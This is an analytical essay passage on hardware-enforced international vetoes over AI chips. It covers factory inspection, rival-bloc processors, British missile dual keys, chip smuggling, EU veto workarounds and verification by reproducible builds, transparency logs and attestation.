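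The change could also affect only some of the chips. Petrie suggests using different licence keys for different batches, so that a thief who stole one set could not unlock every chip. This precaution is sensible, but it would let a manufacturer include a state's key in one batch and omit it from the next, and a state that checked only the first delivery would not notice.

### Watching the factory

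A manufacturer might also agree to one design and secretly build another. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight for guarantee processors:

- A representative of the international body would have to authorise factory machines before they could make a different design.
- Staff from each major bloc would be on site, along with cameras.
- A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and each production line's output would go to randomly chosen test sites.
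- Devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging.
- Inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail, comparing images of the chip with the approved design and checking that the self-disablement mechanism works.
- Each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a particular altered batch.

An attacker would have to defeat most of these layers together. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version would probably make the factory a harder target than chips already in use.

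The strength of the random sample depends on how many devices the attacker alters. If inspectors choose each device with probability p, the chance that they miss all n altered devices is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance that they select at least one is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. With 1,000 altered devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 1−0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but a footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, which is about 37%.)

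| Altered devices | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Inspecting a sample of chips works best against large schemes. A state that wanted to train a frontier model on chips that did not enforce the rules would need thousands of them, and inspectors would very probably pick at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie warn that copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one compromised device, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

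The figures also hold only if inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they spotted the alteration only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%.

Larger samples would help but would cost more. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of 100 altered devices, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, at roughly $25,000 each. If the tests ruined every sampled chip, a 1-in-1,000 sample would have cost about $20 million that quarter and a 3% sample about $590 million.

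Even a perfect inspection only checks that the chips match the approved design. If the manufacturer and five members have openly approved a signer list that omits the other two, every sampled chip will pass. Factory oversight can prevent secret hardware changes, but a state left out of the approved design needs a say in the approval.

### Processors from rival blocs

Governments that do not trust one another's factories could each supply part of the device. Aarne and Petrie outline one arrangement in which everything passes through two security processors that follow the same specification. Two rival blocs each design and manufacture one. If the processors' outputs differ, the device locks down. A backdoor in one processor would therefore do little to get a forbidden computation past the check, because the other processor would still reject it.

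The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one tamper-resistant enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. They hope such duplication would raise the cost of security only from perhaps 5% of the device's price to 10%, and they do not think this would rule out the idea.

The lock-down rule has a drawback for states that fear losing the use of their chips. Neither bloc can unlock a forbidden action alone, but either can stop the device by making its own processor's output differ from the other's. A bloc could therefore use a hidden flaw in its processor to shut down its rival's data centres without a signed command. Designers could remove this danger by letting the device keep running after a mismatch, but either bloc could then cause a mismatch to get around a restriction.

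Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make something its rival could not break. They think this might work for enclosures but not for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

Countries outside both blocs could rely on matched processors only if they trusted the blocs not to collude. In the seven-state authority, two blocs that together included six members could both supply processors that ignored the seventh member's key. The outputs would match and the device would work as normal.

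### Thor: a British key for an American missile

Britain has twice had to decide whether to insist on physical control over American nuclear missiles on its soil, and the first time it got a key. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two governments agreed in February 1958 to deploy the Thor missile, which had a range of 1,500 miles. The United States eventually based 60 of them in England. Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads.

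Any launch required a joint decision by the British and American governments, which sent their orders through separate channels. At the missile, a British officer turned a key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer turned another that armed the warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a launch by ordering its officer not to turn the key.

The locks were not fully reliable. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault in all the missiles. One launch officer recalled that devising ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". The original plan was to store the warheads separately, but the missiles would then have needed at least a day to get ready. In May 1960 the British government decided to keep the warheads fitted, which cut the time to 15 minutes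 but left the second key as America's main physical safeguard.

Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles without American consent. But they consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. Britain's control therefore came from staffing the missiles as well as holding a key. An AI authority's members would usually lack this advantage, since a foreign company's staff might run the data centre and the chips would check signatures automatically.

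The British key became useless once the Thor missiles were retired, although nobody had revoked it. British ministers decided to retire Thor in July 1962. Defence Minister Peter Thorneycroft considered it expensive and unsuitable for striking back after a Soviet attack. The last missiles left service in August 1963.

### Cruise: a new missile without a British key

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe, including 160 cruise missiles in Britain. The United States would own and operate them. Britain could have had a dual key, but the government considered and rejected one at the time, according to a written answer in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. The government relied instead on a 1951 understanding, set out in a communiqué the following year, that the use of American bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision".

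Ministers gave cost as the main public reason. Peter Blaker, a defence minister, told the Commons that Britain had declined the two-key system "in the interests of saving costs" (Hansard, 1981). In February 1983 he explained that dual keys had always depended on the host country owning the missile or other means of delivery (Hansard, 1983). For a dual key, Britain would have had to buy the missiles and provide well over 1,000 extra servicemen, at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Blaker added that every British government since 1952 had accepted the joint-decision arrangement.

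William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister, replied that Thor's terms had been much more explicit and that cost was not crucial. David Penhaligon, another MP, objected that a "maverick" president could fire the missiles whatever the British government did, and wanted the prime minister to have "a physical 'No'". Both accepted that Britain might need the missiles. Some Conservative MPs agreed with them about control. Their motion, preserved in a 10 Downing Street (1983) file, asked for "sovereign physical control" as Britain had had with Thor, but its sponsor withdrew it.

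In the House of Lords in May 1983, Lord Gladwyn asked why, if Britain already had an effective veto, the United States would confirm it with a dual key only if Britain bought the missiles. Lord Glenamara later asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether Britain had a veto. The minister said only that use of the weapons was "subject to joint decision-making", according to Hansard (1983).

Ministers worried less about money than about their allies. UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), the minutes of a secret meeting on 8 March, records fears that asking for a dual key would suggest Britain wanted to restrain the United States, and might harm cooperation on Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying. Italy would ask for a key too. West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in control, and had agreed to take missiles only if another European country did so on similar terms.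 A British request could therefore have wrecked NATO's plan. Ministers also argued that a dual key would make the missiles a weaker deterrent to the Soviet Union.

They reasoned that a president who expected Britain to refuse would have plenty of other weapons under sole American control. This made it less likely that anyone would break the understanding, but it also meant that even a physical key would not have stopped an American nuclear strike launched from elsewhere. It would have stopped one from British soil, which was what Penhaligon wanted.

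Three weeks later, according to UK Cabinet minutes, ministers considered Thor an "unhelpful" precedent and kept a dual key in reserve in case public pressure grew. They also accepted that NATO's supreme commander could move the missiles off their bases in an emergency without further British approval. RAF officers and defence police would have orders, unknown to the Americans, to report any such move to London at once. Britain would thus have early notice and a chance to object, but no physical lock on the missiles.

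The British and American governments updated their secret agreement in 1983. That May, President Reagan said publicly that neither side would act alone, which he called "a sort of veto power" (Burr, 2021, *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*). In December, with the missiles due to become operational, Margaret Thatcher wrote that the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto" and that nobody could fire a cruise missile from Britain without the prime minister's agreement (10 Downing Street, 1983).

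That was probably an accurate prediction. The allies trusted each other, RAF personnel made up much of the force guarding the missiles, and a launch against Britain's wishes would have severely damaged NATO. But Thatcher's assurance depended on American restraint, whereas with Thor a British officer could refuse to turn a key.

Britain's veto was not taken from it, because Britain chose not to ask for a key to the new missile. A key would have meant buying the missiles and upsetting allies. The old missile, Thor, was obsolete, and its key had been an exception. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (1982), Thatcher told David Owen, a former foreign secretary, that the other American systems in Britain had always come under the joint-decision understanding. The case shows how a state can give up physical control when hardware changes, without anyone forcing it to.

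Members of an AI authority could face the same choice every few years. A government whose data centres belong to a foreign cloud company might be offered its key on the next generation of chips if it buys and runs them itself. It might reasonably prefer to save the money and accept a promise of consultation instead. To avoid this, the members could agree before the first chips ship that every later generation will carry all their keys, and settle who will pay for them.

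## Building a second system outside the keyed one

A veto over AI chips cannot stop work done on a parallel system, meaning computing or decision-making capacity that never checks the members' keys. Someone can use such a system without changing the keys, the checking code or the keyed hardware. A British key on the cruise missiles would have had the same limit, because it could not have stopped an American strike launched from elsewhere.

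A member state might build a second system to train models that the rules forbid, or to own chips that no vote can switch off. It would need chips without the members' keys. The authority, or a group of members that dominates it, might want a second system so that it can act against a state without collecting five signatures. It may need only another body or legal procedure with the power to take the same action, and no chips.

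### The chips already in service

When the first keyed chip ships, every other AI chip in the world will be unkeyed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the stock in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs twice as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as two. By this measure, manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

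Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of chips, based on chip makers' sales records and any government registries. The authority could recall some chips and fit them with flexHEG. Owners would register the rest, and inspectors would visit at random to check that each chip was still with its owner and not part of an undeclared cluster. Aarne and Petrie would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, because a registry costs little and makes it much easier to extend oversight later.

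Most of the counting would take place in a few companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This concentration makes a census practical, but it also means one government could exempt more computing power than all the others own. If Washington kept a tenth of its chips off the register for military use, they would amount to about 7% of the world's capacity.

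Aarne and Petrie concede that governments could press companies to falsify their records, and that no census could rule out a secret government data centre. They hope to reduce the unexplained remainder to something like the computing power that people could assemble from consumer graphics cards, which would probably be left unregulated under their approach. But even one per cent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is 500,000, more than the world's largest AI data centre had in June 2025 (about 300,000).

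### Chips that go missing

American export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips when a buyer wants them badly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

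The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or to the wrong buyer. The researchers lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close given how much guesswork both methods involve.

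In one of the largest cases, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In another, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list remain unproven in court.

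Trade statistics can also reveal chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An authority could make comparisons like this without anyone's permission, although a government hiding chips could falsify its own figures.

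Under an AI authority, a member government could itself smuggle chips by reporting that a few thousand had burned out or been stolen, then moving them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and note that the excuse works only if some chips really do go missing. They would therefore have trusted facilities destroy failed flexHEG devices and require owners to explain any period when a device was switched off. The authority can also refuse to renew a missing chip's operating licence. An unkeyed chip has no licence to withhold, so if inspectors lose track of one, they have to find it.

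### Undeclared data centres

If the smuggled chips were all H100s in one place, they would need about 900 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. This assumes that each H100 draws its maximum of 700 watts and that, as Epoch AI estimates, a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Divided among 130 sites of about 5,000 chips each, they would need 7 megawatts per site, as much as many factories use.

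Dividing chips among many sites used to be a serious handicap, because training a model requires chips to exchange data constantly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this handicap to shrink. They give the example of a site with 5,000 chips that could join others in a large training run. Developers with nothing to hide will probably keep using a few huge data centres, but a ban on large runs would push violators towards many small ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on following chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow, instead of searching for data centres.

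Public data gives some idea of how much computing capacity a search for buildings can find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* draws on satellite images and building permits. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that these sources had revealed 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents by March 2026, or 26% of the world's capacity. Intelligence agencies should do better, because the researchers looked for the largest sites first and had no spies. But hardly any of the data centers' owners were trying to hide them.

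In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that outsiders cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres that a state has declared, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install verification hardware in those data centres and check the results, without exposing secrets, in another facility that all sides had inspected. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much computing or power infrastructure a country is building, but Harack and colleagues do not think these methods can reliably show what the computers are doing. The verification hardware would reveal nothing about a site where nobody had installed it.

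People may be the weakest part of a secret project. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology, are likely to be effective. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, unexplained buildings, and companies that look like fronts. Splitting a project across a hundred small sites makes it harder to see from space than a single large site, but requires more people to keep it secret.

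### Making unkeyed chips again

A state could also leave openly, by resuming production of chips without the members' keys. Aarne and Petrie think this would happen gradually, giving the others "a chance to react". No state today has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier AI chips, and they suggest that the members could deliberately keep it that way.

The bottlenecks are real. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips. China has the strongest reasons to build its own supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

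A "gradual" change may still be quick by the standards of diplomacy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly sales of new AI computing capacity double every nine months. If the main producers all left the keys out, keyed chips would soon be in the minority, as with a change of chip generation. A single state that had to replace Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines would need far longer. The time members have to react therefore depends on how much of the supply chain leaves with the defector.

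A flexHEG approver that leaves in secret can also keep its veto. If the other states discover that it is training forbidden models elsewhere, they may want to loosen the rules on their own chips to catch up, but the defector can refuse to sign the update. Aarne and Petrie describe this danger for a state that has secretly broken the protection on its flexHEG devices, and hidden unkeyed chips would create it too. They think the mere possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. Partly for this reason, they lean towards agreements in which chips only report what they are doing, since every side can then abandon the limits as soon as one does.

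The members could agree in advance to suspend the key of any state caught with undeclared chips. That would free the others from that state's veto, but it would also give them a reason to suspend a key because of disputed intelligence.

### The successor to a locked model

Encryption can protect a model that already exists. Under Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, any four of the nine founders could keep the model locked.

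Member states that hold parts of the key to one model could not use them to keep anyone from training another. Training starts from new, usually random weights and adjusts them using data, code and a lot of computing power. It doesn't require the old weights or the key that decrypts them. Whoever runs the training decides whether to encrypt the new weights and who gets a part of the key. The founders could agree that the project will divide the weights of every model it trains, but that rule would not cover a model that one of them trains outside the project.

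The United States, as the strongest founder, would be best placed to build a second system. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and American engineers would return from the project knowing which methods had worked. They might not have to start from nothing, because anyone with access to the first model while it is in use can collect its answers and train a second model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The founders would have approved the use of the first model, but not the training of a second one from its answers.

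Locking the weights is still useful, because a thief cannot run the model and a founder who leaves has to pay for a new training run and wait for the result. The length of this delay depends on how quickly others can match the original effort. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the computing power behind an exceptional model may be fairly ordinary two years later. Better algorithms shorten the delay further by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

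To bind successor systems, the founders would need a say over training itself, for instance through chips that will not start a large training run without enough signatures. The veto would then cover every model trained on those chips, but it could again be bypassed by using hidden chips or chips that don't require keys.

### The Fiscal Compact: a treaty beside the treaty

Governments have also moved a decision out of reach of a veto without building anything. In December 2011, during the euro crisis, Germany and France wanted to write stricter budget rules into the European Union's treaties, which required all 27 members to agree. The British prime minister, David Cameron, asked for safeguards for Britain's financial industry in return. The others would not grant them, and Cameron refused to agree to the change.

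The rest went ahead with a separate treaty, which 25 states signed on 2 March 2012. Only Britain and the Czech Republic stayed out. Its main part, the Fiscal Compact, requires governments to write a limit on structural deficits, normally 0.5% of GDP, into national law. The treaty would take effect once 12 of the 17 countries then using the euro had ratified it, so no single parliament or referendum could veto it. Countries that did not ratify would lose access to new loans from the euro area's rescue fund.

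Britain objected partly because the new treaty relied on the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice, which belonged to all 27 members. The Commission would report on whether each signatory had adopted the deficit rule, and the Court could fine one that ignored a ruling. Cameron questioned whether 25 states could use common institutions without the consent of the other two. Defenders replied that the EU treaties let the Court hear disputes that member states agree to send to it, and that EU law prevailed wherever it conflicted with the new treaty. Britain formally reserved its legal position but never brought a case.

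The Court soon ruled on a similar arrangement. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, had challenged the treaty that created the rescue fund, which the euro countries had also concluded outside the EU framework. In November 2012 the Court held that states could give the Commission and the European Central Bank tasks under such a treaty, provided the tasks did not alter the essential character of the powers those bodies already had. The case concerned the rescue fund, but its reasoning made a challenge to the Fiscal Compact look much less promising.

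Britain could no longer block the new rules, but they did not bind it. Members of an AI authority could do the same. If four of the seven wanted a lower limit on training runs and could not get a fifth vote, they could sign their own agreement, apply the limit to their own data centres and ask the authority's inspectors to check compliance. The other three would have no real grievance about that, but they would if the four then sold advanced chips only to countries that joined, much as the euro countries reserved the rescue fund for those that ratified the new rules.

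### Article 122: the same freeze under another rule

In December 2025 the EU used a different procedure to bind the members that objected. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of them held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The freeze was a foreign-policy sanction that expired every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so any one of them could release the money by refusing. Hungary and Slovakia were critical of the EU's policy towards Russia, and other governments feared that one of the two would refuse at the next deadline, 31 January 2026.

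On 12 December the Council, in which the member governments vote, adopted a regulation that prohibited the return of the assets to Russia. It was based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation". Such measures need only a qualified majority, which is 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia, which together have about 3% of the population, voted against, but blocking the measure would have taken at least four states with more than 35%.

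| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Foreign-policy sanctions | Article 122 |
| Approval | All 27 states | A qualified majority |
| Smallest group that can block approval | One state | Four states with over 35% of the population |
| If nobody acts | The freeze ends within six months | The freeze continues |

The change in the last row may matter most. Previously a single state could end the freeze by doing nothing. Now a government that wants to end it has to persuade the Commission to propose ending it and a qualified majority to agree. The EU's other sanctions on Russia kept the old procedure, so Hungary kept its veto over them.

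The Commission defended the regulation on economic grounds, arguing that the war had damaged Europe's economy and that giving Russia access to such a sum would prolong the war and worsen the damage. The EU had used Article 122 for urgent measures before, including loans to protect jobs in the pandemic and limits on energy companies' revenues in 2022. The article also applies "without prejudice" to other procedures in the treaties, which supporters could read as allowing its use even when another procedure is available.

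Opponents answer that the same phrase protects the other procedures from being sidestepped. The treaties' specific procedure for financial sanctions on foreign countries starts with a unanimous foreign-policy decision. Under another article, the EU's economic powers must not affect foreign-policy procedures. The timing also helps their case, because the economic danger had existed since 2022, but the governments turned to Article 122 only when they feared a veto. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the move unlawful.

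EU judges resolve disputes over a measure's legal basis by looking at its aim and content, not only its label. At the time of the vote, no EU court had decided whether Article 122 could replace a foreign-policy veto in this way. The European Parliament had sued the Council earlier that year over the article's separate use for €150 billion of defence loans, because the procedure gives Parliament no vote. A lawsuit does not suspend an EU regulation unless the judges order it, so a member whose veto was bypassed unlawfully can still have to live with the result for years.

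An AI treaty could easily contain a clause like Article 122. It might require five signatures to disable a data centre's chips, but elsewhere let a simple majority take "economic measures" in an emergency. Four members could then order their companies to cut off the data centre's spare parts, software support and cloud customers. The chips would still check signatures correctly, but they would have little work to do. To prevent this, the drafters would have to require five votes for any action that disables a member's computing, not just for the command to disable the chips.

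### What a second system costs its builder

The expense would deter small states but not large ones. At about $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion before buildings and power, and Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. The larger problem is that a hidden fleet has to keep growing to maintain its share of the world's chips. Smuggled chips made up 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Without new deliveries, their share would fall to a little over 1% after a year, and each delivery is another chance for someone to notice.

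A secret model is also hard to profit from. Aarne and Petrie note that releasing one would reveal an unverified training run. This should discourage companies, which need customers, more than it discourages armies.

Whether a government would take the risk depends on how much it values winning. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can keep an agreement or race for dominance. In a simplified version, the existing balance is worth 1 to each bloc, victory is worth 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. A bloc that defects first has a 75% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the probability of catastrophe is c, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c), which is less than 1 when c is above about 11%. So a modest perceived risk of catastrophe is enough to hold the agreement together, in line with Aarne and Petrie's figure of about 10%. But if a government values victory at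 3, defecting is the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 56%.

When members build a second system to get around a veto, the authority mainly loses legitimacy. Its inspectors work inside member states, and a state whose veto was bypassed may stop admitting inspectors. It could also start hiding chips, which would make the authority's count of everyone else's chips less useful. Members that expected to be outvoted next would also have reason to object, even if they agreed with the decision.

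In the Russian case this worry restrained the majority only slightly. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted for the regulation but stated that their votes did not commit them to any later use of the frozen assets. A week later, EU leaders set aside a plan to lend Ukraine money against those assets and agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly instead. Backing that loan with the EU budget required unanimity, and the deal exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. The other states had found a way around Hungary's veto for the freeze but not for the loan, so Hungary could still use it to win concessions.

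## How a member can tell whether its key still works

Hungary knew that it had lost its veto over the frozen Russian assets, because the other governments outvoted it in the open. A member of a keyed AI authority might not know. Its private key produces the same signatures whether or not the chips still require them, so the state has to examine the code and data on the chips. It needs to establish four things:

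- The vendor compiled the same source code that the state's engineers reviewed.
- The chips run that compiled code.
- The data stored on the chips include the state's current public key and the agreed threshold.
- Nobody can bring about the same action by another path.

Good tools exist for checking code. Ruling out another path is much harder.

### Compiling the source a second time

A state can check for tampering like that at SolarWinds by compiling the source code itself and comparing the hash of its build with the hash of the vendor's file.

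The comparison works only if the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary software often fails this test because, for example, the compiler writes the date or the name of its working folder into the file, or processes files in whatever order the disk lists them. Engineers call a build reproducible once they have removed such differences. Members of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026), a paper about a tool that monitors these builds. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds that an outsider has to find out the exact source version, build environment and instructions, and that publishers often leave this information incomplete.

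Few developers make it easy for outsiders to check that a program was built from its published source code, even where security depends on it. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of programs that run in a protected part of a processor and use attestation to prove what they are. Only 27 came with both the source code and a reference version to compare against. The researchers reproduced ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished details. For one Microsoft program, the missing detail was a folder name. Two other products created a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match.

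Most of the failures that the researchers could explain came from poor documentation or convenient shortcuts. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed had not made reproducibility a priority, so an authority could probably get much better results by requiring reproducibility from the start. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes a rule worth copying from F-Droid, an Android app store. If a developer marks an app as reproducible and F-Droid's own build does not match, F-Droid does not publish it. But someone has to rebuild the software, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, even for software that anyone could check.

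### A compiler that hides its changes

Seven governments could all get the same fingerprint and still be wrong to trust the software. To produce identical files they have to use the same compiler, which is also a compiled program and, if tampered with, could insert the same hidden change into every government's copy.

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two secret additions. One recognised Unix's login program and gave it an extra password that opened any account. The other recognised the compiler's own source code and put both additions into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, its author could delete both additions from the source, and the compiler would restore them whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source. A person who read all the source code would find nothing wrong. A compiler could alter the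 firmware code that verifies signatures in the same way.

David A. Wheeler's answer, called diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler, T, to check a suspect one, A. The states compile A's source code with T to get a new program, A₁. Its machine code differs from A's because T translated it, but it should behave like A if neither compiler has been tampered with. The states then compile A's source twice more, once with A₁ and once with A itself. The two results should be identical, since A and A₁ are supposed to translate in the same way. If they differ, something in one of the compilers is missing from the source. If they match, an attacker could have escaped detection only by putting the same hidden change into T as well.

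Mistrust between governments is useful here, because each government can supply its own T. But a compiler is only one of the programs that handle the firmware. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack hidden in a utility that trims compiled files. The original build and every rebuild used the same altered utility, so the fingerprints matched. The states would have to check every tool in the build this way, which is a good reason to keep the build simple.

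### A public record of every release

A state can reproduce one release without learning whether the vendor has signed others. A transparency log, which is a public list that its operator can extend but cannot rewrite without detection, is meant to reveal them. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. If chips accept only code listed in the log, a release has to appear there before anyone can install it.

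The protection comes from a hash tree. Suppose the log holds eight releases. The operator hashes each one, which gives h₁ to h₈, and then combines those hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h₁₂ is the hash of h₁ and h₂ together. Hashing the results in pairs gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives a single root for the whole log. Changing any release would change the root.

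To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The chip hashes release 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If it ends up with the published root, the release is in the log. The proof's length grows only logarithmically with the number of releases, so a proof for a million releases needs about 20 hashes.

A state can also check that nobody has changed earlier entries in the log. If it saved the root when the log held four releases, it has h₁₂₃₄. Once the log reaches eight, the operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the state confirms that hashing the two together gives the new root. If the operator had altered release 2 in the meantime, the result would not match.

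A dishonest operator might instead keep two logs. Inspectors would see a log in which release 8 is the version they approved, while the chips in one country would get a log in which release 8 ignores that country's key. Each log is internally consistent, so nobody who sees only one of them would notice. Readers of the two logs can catch the operator by comparing roots. The operator signs every root together with the number of releases it covers, so two different signed roots for eight releases prove that it kept two logs. The operator also cannot merge the logs later, because no new root would be consistent with both.

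Chips in a sealed data centre cannot compare roots with foreign inspectors. The authority could address this by making chips accept a root only if several governments have also signed it. The operator would then need those governments' help to maintain a second log.

### A signed report from the chip

The log lists the code that chips may run. To learn what a particular chip is running, a state requests an attestation and sends a random number with the request, which prevents anyone from replying with an old attestation. The chip, which hashed its code as it started, signs that hash and the random number with a key that no other chip has. The state verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one from its own build.

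The hash may not cover the signer list. Wilde and colleagues describe it as a fingerprint of the program's initial code and data, so a list that the chip loads later might not be included. Intel's newer system, TDX, reports five measurements, four of which can change while the program runs. When the researchers rebuilt one blockchain program for TDX, only the initial measurement and one other matched the official release. The developers never replied to questions about the other three. A member state should insist that each report include a hash of the signer list, the threshold and the version number. It knows all seven public keys, so it can calculate the correct hash in advance.

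A report also describes a single moment, so it would miss a temporary change like the one Arbitrum's council made. The log would still contain the temporary release, provided that the chips blocked any software that wasn't logged.

A larger difficulty is that the state must know the signing key is inside a genuine chip. The manufacturer vouches for this by signing a certificate for each chip's key. But it could also certify a key kept on an ordinary computer, where a program could sign reports describing the approved code while the real chips ran something else. Some customers leave the whole check to an attestation service, which the hardware vendor may run. If that vendor can also sign firmware, the state is relying on a company that could bypass its veto to report whether that has happened.

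A state can check the certificates itself instead of relying on the service, but the manufacturer still issues them. Inspectors at the factory could record each chip's public key and publish it in a log, so that a key invented later would stand out. Using several manufacturers would also help. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and settling disagreements by a two-thirds vote. If each processor also signed its own report, no single manufacturer could fake all three.

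When the chips are in another country, their owner may also try to falsify the reports. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version of this technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device checks the servers' attestations against the log before it sends anything, then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If Apple installed an unlogged version on a server, that server could not decrypt users' requests.

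The design works because the user's device has something the server needs. A member state could get similar leverage by refusing to sign operating licences for chips whose reports do not match. This would help it restrain other countries' chips but would not protect its own from a shutdown.

Outsiders can inspect much of PCC. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. But Apple publishes source code only for certain components, and it may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before publishing the compiled software. Until then, the log contains a fingerprint of code that the public cannot examine. A state that wants to protect its veto should insist that each release be published before any chip accepts it.

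In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Both measures would suit an AI authority. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the expansion also means users have to trust more vendors and supply chains. Users can see each software release, but Apple alone still approves it.

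Apple also commissions outside audits. The report for the year to 30 April 2026 covers how the company sets up, verifies and protects the servers. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves. A member state could use an audit like this as evidence about the hardware, but could learn little from it about whether the checking code worked.

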